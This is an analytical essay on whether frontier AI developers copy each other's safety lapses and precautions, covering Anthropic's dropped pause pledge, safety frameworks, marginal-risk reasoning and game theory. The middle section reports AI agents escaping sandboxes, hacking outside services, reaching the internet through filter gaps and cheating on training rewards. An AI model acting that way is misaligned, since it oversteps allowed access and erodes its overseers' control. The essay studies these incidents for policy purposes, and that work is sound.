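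Only some of these reasons depend on competitors. A pause would be less of a disadvantage if everyone paused, so careful rivals would have relieved much of the pressure that Karnofsky described. But they would not have made the biology tests clearer or the highest security standard easier to meet. Anthropic might therefore have rewritten its policy even if it had expected its rivals to be careful, though perhaps it would have kept the promise to pause.

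### Was it ever a promise to stop alone?

If Anthropic never promised to stop while others continued, the rewrite mostly made an existing condition easier to see. The 2024 policy partly supports this view. It had a competitor clause in a footnote, which Williams and Freund say made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to amend the policy. Karnofsky regarded the old approach of specific commitments as a mistake, though critics disagree about whether he had been consistent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought he had been. Another commenter on the forum pointed to Karnofsky's 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment, which described commitments to delay AI development if safeguards were not ready. But the same report suggested an escape clause for developers with less careful rivals.

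Other people at Anthropic had described the policy as binding. In an online exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that it was unclear when the company would pause under the 2023 policy. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the commitment to pause and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

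Hubinger has since said that he was explaining what limits the policy set, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. His words can be read that way, but that reading would not have reassured a critic who wanted to know whether the company would stop.

Thomas thinks the new policy is better than the old one but concedes much of the complaint. He thinks many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the original text, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself among those at fault. He also accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people worried about AI safety, but thinks Anthropic's reputation for not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more.

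People further from the company had formed the same impression. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, the research organisation's co-executive director, took the policy to mean that Anthropic would "stop building" models it could not control.

The competitor clause is a weaker defense than it looks. The 2023 policy, which Hubinger was defending, had only the emergency exception. Even the 2024 clause depended on what a rival did, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, as Mowshowitz points out. Readers of the old footnote could have expected Anthropic to make an exception someday, but not to abandon the rule before it needed one.

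The right to amend the policy is a better defense, because the policy included it from the start. But if Anthropic could withdraw any commitment whenever its board agreed, it had not bound itself to anything, and employees should not have used the policy to silence doubts about whether the company would pause.

### What outsiders made of the rewrite

Many of Anthropic's critics thought that it had broken a promise but was right to drop the policy. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said that Anthropic should never have published it. He still wanted the company held to account, because promises lose their value if companies face no penalty for breaking them. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought that a good reason for breaking a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences. He also gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before having to act on it.

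Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more favourable. They compared three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

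Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, rejected competition as an excuse. He told Axios that the AI companies had stalled regulation for years, so "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If he is right, the excuse is much weaker, because a company can hardly blame pressure that it helped to create. The charge fits Anthropic less well than some of its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing California's Senate Bill 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Williams and Freund still thought that the company was doing less for regulation than its own argument required.

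The dispute was still going on in October 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the rewrite among decisions he thought were at odds with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply and summarises his defense, which is that the rewrite was necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic has far more influence on industry standards when it is at the frontier, which is again the argument from influence.

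There is now some evidence of what Anthropic does without the promise. Instead of firm commitments, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as non-binding. Mowshowitz doubted that such goals would put as much pressure on the company as the threat of a pause. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. But Anthropic chose goals that it thought it could reach, so meeting one early is little evidence of what it would do if safety required large sacrifices.

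The delay that Anthropic announced on November 30 is a better test. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company is putting off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had refused nine months earlier to promise that it would stop alone, but this time it slowed down without waiting for its competitors.

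This weakens Kaplan's claim that stopping training at Anthropic would not help anyone, at least for short delays, but it does not refute the February argument, which also covered pauses that might last years. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it could afford a six-week delay more easily than most companies. In the same announcement, Amodei called for a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would hold every developer to roughly the rule that Anthropic had withdrawn for itself.

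### How often had a rival gone first?

| Episode | Had a rival already relaxed a similar commitment? | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its ban on military uses, January 2024 | No | Simpler rules; some national security work fits its mission |
| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge, February 2025 | Yes, though not an identical one | Competition between countries |
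| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, March 2025 | Yes | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a card, April 2025 | Yes | Not a frontier model |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | No | Theft by insiders adds little to the main risks |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a card, July 2025 | Yes | None |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Not a promise to pause, though rivals had lapsed in other ways | Expected carelessness by rivals; unclear tests; politics; unworkable requirements |

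A rival had moved first in four of the seven episodes, but the company did not give this as its reason in any of them. In a fifth, Anthropic's rewrite, the company relied largely on a lapse it expected from a rival. The remaining two, OpenAI's military policy and Anthropic's security standard, had other causes.

All seven cases concern AI developers directly, but they are too few to support a percentage, and the three late safety reports came within four months of one another in the same market. The reasons are also the ones the companies themselves gave. A company may offer a technical explanation rather than admit it is copying a careless rival, so the stated reasons could undercount cases of matching. They could also overcount them, since a company that wants to relax a commitment anyway may cite competition because it sounds respectable.

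The list also leaves out every case in which a rival lapsed and a developer kept its word. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of its release in May 2025, weeks after Google and OpenAI had released models without one. Without a full count of such cases, nobody can calculate how much a rival's lapse raises the chance that a developer will follow. The seven episodes do show that developers have relaxed commitments when no rival had broken one first, and that the most far-reaching withdrawal so far relied on a prediction about rivals, not on anything they had already done.

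## When one developer tightens its rules, do rivals follow?

If developers reciprocate, they should copy each other's precautions as well as their lapses. Copied precautions are the better evidence of reciprocity, because a company that copies a lapse saves money whether or not it cares about reciprocity. To copy a precaution, it has to spend money and give up time it could have used to get ahead. The evidence comes directly from AI developers but covers only a few cases.

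### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. All three used the same if-then design. No law required any of them, so the later two look like imitations of the first.

But before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul summit.

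Governments' influence is clearer after Seoul. The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all did so that month. If they had simply been copying Anthropic, they would have had no particular reason to wait seventeen months and then publish almost together.

Imitation probably explains the content of the later frameworks better than their timing. In Seoul, governments asked for the kinds of thresholds and safeguards that three developers had already written down. Legislators then borrowed from the companies' frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. One developer's precaution can therefore spread to rivals that would not have copied it voluntarily.

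Fewer developers adopted the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, the promise to pause. METR found that several other developers' frameworks set no conditions for halting development, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise in February 2026. Publishing a framework demands little compared with stopping work on a model, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a developer that stopped.

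### Why OpenAI slowed down

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could safely resume.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model, which it said had no part in the Hugging Face attack. As its framework required, OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

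On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward, and the model may learn to cheat or break rules to get it. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

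OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If a developer with 1,000 chips uses 300 to run models that need monitoring, the monitoring would take about 60 more, or 6 percent of the total. A less careful rival could use those 60 chips for training. OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the security work, but gave no figure.

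OpenAI acted after its own accident and, in Astra's case, under its own rule, not to reciprocate a rival's restraint. It also kept its largest run on hold after Anthropic had said publicly that it did not need to pause. This is some evidence that a fixed threshold can slow a developer even when its closest competitor has not promised to slow down too.

Political pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision. On August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a letter that their companies were losing control of their technology. TechSpot wondered how much he had influenced the decision.

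### Anthropic's case against a pause

Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on August 14. In it, the company argued that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their intended goals, from "very low" to "low".

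Anthropic had also had accidents that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, discusses three cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's models therefore did not need to escape from a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), whereas OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to escape from one.

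Anthropic had also done some of the work earlier. In April it began a pause of about a month on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which models train. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use, including tasks that models could not complete and rewards they could earn by cheating. It took those environments out of training until it had fixed them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

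To find out what these precautions had achieved, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. If these results carry over to real conditions, Anthropic had less to fix in August than OpenAI did. But Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and it acknowledged that its training had still included some flawed environments.

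The weak point was the assumption that Anthropic would follow its safeguards. In the same August report, the company disclosed that some of its filters against biological weapons had been off from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a different danger from rogue agents, but it is hard to rely on a company's safeguards after an eleven-month failure.

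Anthropic revealed on August 31 that it had also paused some training. It had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after the incidents, along with cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The training pause was probably under way when Anthropic published its argument that no pause was necessary. The two can be consistent, because Anthropic had stopped only part of its training and its report was about a broader halt. But outsiders had reason to think that OpenAI was slowing down alone.

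OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to investigate its own tests in July and to strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic was learning from a rival's accident rather than reciprocating OpenAI's pause. It would have had the same reason to act if OpenAI had described the attack without pausing anything.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry instead attributed both companies' pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that staff at several developers had signed.

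### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI announced no comparable pauses in August, although Meta had recently had an accident much like Anthropic's. A model it was developing hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website. Meta also received Sanders's letter, which put it under the same political pressure as Anthropic, and it had OpenAI's public example to follow. It may have paused without announcing it, as Anthropic did.

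Most leading developers soon agreed in principle that they should slow down. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed early that afternoon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Meta was not part of this exchange.

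Agreement of this kind requires very little sacrifice. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to acting on the agreement. The companies' proposals mostly depended on cooperation and some regulation. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know they were only after favorable regulation or votes.

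OpenAI soon stopped again, but because of another accident. On September 20 an AI agent in training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. The agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. In its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

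OpenAI's training pause became public only around September 25, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), and OpenAI ended it on October 1. None of its main rivals announced a matching pause, even though three of their leaders had endorsed a slower pace that month.

This was a weak test because rivals had less than a week to respond. They also may not have had the same gap in their networks, and a company with nothing to repair would gain little safety from stopping for a few days. The August pause was even harder to match because OpenAI disclosed it only afterwards and never said when its slowdown had begun. The longer delay Anthropic announced in November gives competitors more time, but it is too recent to show whether any will follow.

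### What would count as a match?

Suppose Lab A pauses a large training run for two months to install better monitoring. Lab B has not had an accident and no government has asked it to act, but it postpones its own run until its monitoring is similarly good. It says it can wait because Lab A is waiting, and it lets outsiders check. This would be good evidence that restraint can spread through reciprocity.

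To show restraint, Lab B would have to give something up. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release a strong internal model called Model 2, but that decision may not show restraint. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company told Axios it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Anthropic was also using Model 2 heavily for its own work.

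The order of events can mislead too. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected companies because of its hacking abilities. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalizing a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic, since it already had a program that gave trusted users access to cybersecurity tools and had probably been working on the product for more than two days.

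A matching pause need not be the same length. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not accepting a fixed delay. On this view, Lab B would not have to stop at all if it already had the monitoring that Lab A was installing. Anthropic made a similar argument in August. But equal standards are harder to check than equal delays, because outsiders need to see inside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

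The closest a rival has come so far to matching another developer's new commitment is on access for external evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would unilaterally give them the same level of access as employees, and called on other developers to do so too. Altman said the same day that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would also give evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

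The companies took longer to carry out their promises. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. The team may publicly explain the limits of its work, but it works under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

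Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, voluntary commitments that leading developers signed with President Trump on September 29. It did not mention Altman's pledge. So even in this case, it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was following Anthropic and how much it was keeping a promise to the government.

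GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published between the pledges and the agreements, offers a standard for judging both companies. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. OpenAI could meet the recommendation for continuous assessment only if it extends or replaces its four-month pilot with Apollo Research.

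## Is matching a less careful rival harmless?

Rivals have rarely copied a developer's restraint, so a careful developer may well have to compete with a careless one. According to the marginal-risk argument, if the careless company's model already gives everyone a dangerous capability, the careful company may be paying for safeguards that no longer protect anybody. This argument goes further than the arguments from punishment and competition because it implies that matching the rival does no harm and so hardly needs an excuse.

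### The argument at its strongest

In the weapons example, Lab A's filters cost money, delay a useful model and sometimes block honest biologists. If a terrorist can get the same advice from Lab B, Lab A could do more good by spending the money on a danger it can still reduce.

Developers make this case in their policies. In a passage that Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk. Google DeepMind relies on the same idea when it discusses the social value of safeguards, and Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that society should care about the total risk from all developers, not one company's share.

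Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives two reasons to expect that somebody will eventually make a dangerous model available without safeguards, whatever the careful developers do. The first is that any given AI capability becomes cheaper and easier to produce over time, so more developers acquire it and they are less likely to all take the same precautions. The second is that thieves could steal a careful company's model and run it with few precautions.

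Karnofsky thought that governments would need to regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves, so he did not see voluntary matching as the answer. His suggested escape clause was narrower in one respect than the clauses companies adopted, because it required the careless rival to be close to building a more capable model. Under Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's 2025 clause, the rival's model only has to reach the same threshold, even though one model above that threshold can help an attacker much more than another.

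The argument has some precedent in biology. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, which limits how careless any of them can be.

### What a company has to establish

Before a company lowers a safeguard on these grounds, it has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguard would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

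The first two are hard to establish because companies know little about each other's models. Even with good access, safeguards are difficult to compare, since one company may rely on filters and another on training, and the two may work equally well. Williams and colleagues found that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their own safeguards work, let alone a competitor's. Companies can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a careless rival has little reason to cooperate.

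Mistakes about a rival also tend to weaken safeguards rather than strengthen them. If Lab A overestimates Lab B's model, or overlooks some of Lab B's safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards for no good reason. If it makes the opposite mistake, it keeps the safeguards it has. So even random errors will sometimes lead a company to lower its safeguards wrongly, and commercial pressure biases the errors in that direction.

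Lab A could also find each of the three claims fairly convincing and still have good reason to doubt that all three are true. If it is 80 percent sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it should be only about 51 percent sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Perfect information about Lab B would settle only the first two claims. Whether Lab A's decision adds risk depends on the kind of harm.

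### When attackers have a choice of models

The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker may need only one helpful model. Even in that case, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

Matching a less careful rival is harmless only if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Information about the model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and some attackers will use the best-known chatbot. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from an online service to a model that users have to run themselves can take hardware and skill.

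Suppose 100 people want help with a biological attack, and all of them already use Lab A's model. Only 30 know that Lab B's model would help them and can get it to work, so Lab A's filters still stop the other 70. If Lab A drops its filters because "the advice is already out there", the number of people who can get that advice rises from 30 to 100.

The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely and cite research showing that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at solving technical problems. In that case, Lab A's decision would help even the 30 people who were already using Lab B's model.

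These are researchers' judgments about AI models, not measurements of what attackers do. They show that a company can't conclude its own safeguards have become useless just because a rival's model exists, but they don't show that matching always adds to the risk of misuse.

### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents are different, because the victims did not go looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot without proper safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million. If Lab B has 50 million users, it would harm 50 of them. If Lab A has 200 million users and drops the same safeguards, it would harm another 200. Lab B's carelessness does not make Lab A's users safer, so it does not reduce the harm Lab A causes by dropping its safeguards.

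The argument is weaker still for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Each badly protected model adds a separate chance of disaster. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of two models causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. With six models, it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.85 percent.

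Although the sixth company could point to five careless rivals, its model would still add about 0.95 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the first company added when no other developer was careless.

The 5.85 percent figure assumes that the six models fail independently. If they all had the same hidden flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, the later ones would add less risk, and in the extreme case the total would stay at 1 percent. Williams and colleagues suggest, however, that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which would push the total above 5.85 percent. Nobody knows the true figures, but a company that treats its own contribution as negligible has to assume that its model would fail in almost exactly the same circumstances as its rivals' models.

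This is a problem for policies that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's 2026 policy is unconditional about known biological weapons, where the marginal-risk argument is fairly strong. But it depends on competitors for models that can automate AI research, where the argument is weak because loss of control is one of the main dangers. Anthropic can still defend this condition with the argument from influence, but it would then have to show that matching a rival does more good than harm, which is much harder than showing that it does no harm.

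### How small increases add up

Even if every company correctly estimates how much risk it adds, the industry can end up with far more risk than any of them would have accepted at the start. Suppose six companies take turns relaxing a safeguard, and each accepts a 5 percent relative increase in total risk because it considers that too small to matter. Total risk is 1.34 times its starting level after one round (1.05⁶) and 3.2 times after four (1.05²⁴).

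If the risk began at 1 percent, the first company added only 0.05 percentage points. Each of the 24 decisions could arguably meet OpenAI's condition that an adjustment not "meaningfully" increase overall risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others all follow at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep" from comparisons of this kind.

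The slow version happens because each company measures the risk it adds against the current level, which already includes the other companies' earlier increases. Measuring against a fixed starting level would prevent this. If the six companies agreed never to let total risk rise more than 5 percent above its original level, the first company would use up the whole allowance, and the second would have to keep its safeguards.

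Anthropic already measures risk against a fixed baseline in one part of its policy. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of the baseline is a world where only the best AI models of 2023 are available. A rival's later release therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model look less dangerous by comparison.

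The starting point also matters because companies can excuse each other. Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. But Lab B's risk may be avoidable, for example if a regulator could order it to install filters. Once Lab A has dropped its filters too, the regulator must deal with two companies. Each can then truthfully say that installing filters would achieve little while the other's model remains available without them, even though most of the danger would disappear if both installed them.

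### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Economists call this reasoning the replacement excuse, the argument that an act does no harm because someone else would do it anyway. None of the experiments on it involved AI companies; the participants were students or ordinary consumers deciding about small sums of money. The results therefore show how tempting the excuse is to individuals, but they don't show how often a company's board will accept it.

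In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied what happens when people can doubt that their own choice decides the outcome. In the experiment, as reported in the working-paper version (Falk and Szech, 2017), participants in Bonn, mostly students, could either receive 10 euros and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or receive nothing and let it live. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

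Some participants decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 percent of them chose the money. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without knowing what the rest of the group would do. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent took it. The excuse changed the behaviour of only about one person in eight, but because one person per group was enough, the share of mice that died rose from 46 percent to 100 percent.

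Participants' beliefs about the others mattered a great deal. Seventeen participants guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, which would make their own choice decisive, and only one of them took it. People may adjust such guesses to justify what they have done, so in a second experiment Falk and Szech asked people who were not involved to predict the results. These predictions were similar to the participants' own.

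That second experiment is closer to the situation of a developer whose rival has already lapsed. Participants chose between 10 euros for themselves and a donation of 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 percent took the 10 euros. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3 percent took the money when everyone chose at once, and 72.1 percent did when they chose one after another and could see the earlier choices.

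People who went first in these sequences were about as generous as people who decided alone. But once one member had taken the money, almost nobody later in the sequence gave it up. Only two of the 30 groups saved their donation. When the groups repeated the task, selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points among those who chose at the same time and 14.2 points among those who chose in turn, compared with less than one point among people who decided alone.

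Falk and Szech designed their experiment so that the excuse was true. The donation was already lost, so the people who followed did the charity no further harm. But a developer that matches a rival usually can't be sure that its excuse is true, and for accidents and loss of control it is probably false. The experiment therefore suggests that one lapse can spread quickly when people believe the excuse, but it doesn't make the excuse any more valid.

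Some people reject the excuse even when they believe it is true. In the mouse groups, about 18 percent of the participants who thought their choice had no chance of deciding the outcome still refused the money. Falk and Szech suggest that these participants were following a moral rule rather than weighing consequences. Anyone who reasons this way could object to Lab A breaking its promise even if the breach added no risk.

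### Can a social norm block the excuse?

A clear shared rule against an act might stop people from using the excuse. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested this in a series of experiments. In their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. In the more cautious published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) conclude only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

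Other evidence suggests that a norm may not be enough in a competitive market. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, describes experiments in which five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation of about 1.50 euros to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each trader could make only one trade in one market and up to three in another, so a trader who held back could reduce the total number of trades. In a third market, any trader could take up all the available trades, so holding back did not reduce the total if the others kept trading.

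In the first two markets, 16 percent and 32 percent of participants tried to make trades that earned very little and did comparatively large harm. In the third, 83 percent did. Yet participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so more of those in the third were acting against their own view of what was right.

This collapse was just as complete in groups the researchers had assembled from people with middling moral preferences, so a few unscrupulous traders did not cause it. In a further test, participants who learned that many others had traded in an earlier session became more active themselves. This supports the replacement excuse as the explanation, because only their beliefs about other people had changed.

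The market for AI resembles the third market in that a large developer can often serve customers whom another turns away. But there are few frontier developers, and one with a clear technical lead can prevent some harms by holding back. Norms are also less settled than in the experiments. Most people agree that companies should not help terrorists make weapons, but there is no comparable agreement on how closely a company should monitor AI agents that do its research. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, developers will find the excuse most tempting for safeguards like monitoring, where norms are unsettled. Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that developers may also use it for safeguards that most people agree on.

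Stating the excuse may make it more persuasive. For *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,369 people in Germany to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some choices led to a real payment to the participant or a real donation to reduce emissions. One group read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, people who read such statements made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. They also thought that selfish choices were more common.

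A competitor clause puts a similar statement into a company's policy before anyone has lapsed, so it could make employees and rivals more willing to accept a later relaxation. But a consumer choosing a train ticket is in a very different situation from a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

### When the argument does hold

Lab A's case for matching Lab B is strongest when Lab B has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose Lab B's model gives reliable advice on a known weapon, runs on ordinary computers and is well known among potential attackers. If an attacker who has Lab B's model would get no further help from an unfiltered version of Lab A's, then Lab A's filters against that weapon add very little protection.

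Similar reasoning applies to some security measures. A thief gains little by stealing Lab A's weights if an equally capable model is free to download. Google DeepMind relied on this point when it reserved the right to adjust its security levels. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with open models for security risks, but it is less clear whether it does so for other safety risks.

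In both cases the argument justifies dropping only the redundant safeguard. Lab A would still have to protect its own users from harmful advice and keep control of its own AI agents, because Lab B's published weights do not reduce those dangers. Lab A also could not use the argument for a new model that was clearly better than Lab B's at helping attackers, because attackers could not get equivalent help elsewhere. The leading developers, which wrote most of the competitor clauses, will often be in that position with their newest models.

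## Does answering a breach in kind restore a norm or end it?

Matching Lab B's lapse usually adds some risk, so Lab A may justify it as punishment. If the threat of punishment makes developers keep their commitments, a little extra risk now might prevent much more later. Nobody has tested this directly on AI developers, so the evidence comes from game theory, experiments with students and the conduct of states at war.

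### How a threat can sustain cooperation

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In the version below, each lab decides whether to keep its filters, and the numbers are the points each lab earns in a round.

| | Lab B keeps its filters | Lab B drops its filters |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps its filters | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Lab A drops its filters | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

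If the labs play only once, each scores more without filters, whatever the other does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other lab keeps its filters, and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops them. So both drop their filters and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them.

Repetition changes the calculation because a player can use one move to reward or punish an earlier one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. The best-known way to do this is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod (2000), a political scientist whose computer tournaments made tit for tat famous, credits this kind of cooperation to the "shadow of the future".

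Suppose Lab A plays tit for tat, and after every round there is a 90 percent chance of another. The game then lasts ten rounds on average. If Lab B always keeps its filters, it expects 30 points. If it drops them for good, it gets 5 points once and 1 point a round after that, or about 14 in all.

Lab B would also do worse if it dropped its filters just once and then went back to its promise. It would get 5 points in the first round and nothing in the second, when Lab A retaliates. If it kept its filters, it would get 3 points in the first round and have a 90 percent chance of 3 more in the second, for an expected total of 5.7.

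Breaching leaves Lab B better off if the chance of another round is below two-thirds, because its expected loss from retaliation is then less than the 2 points it gains.

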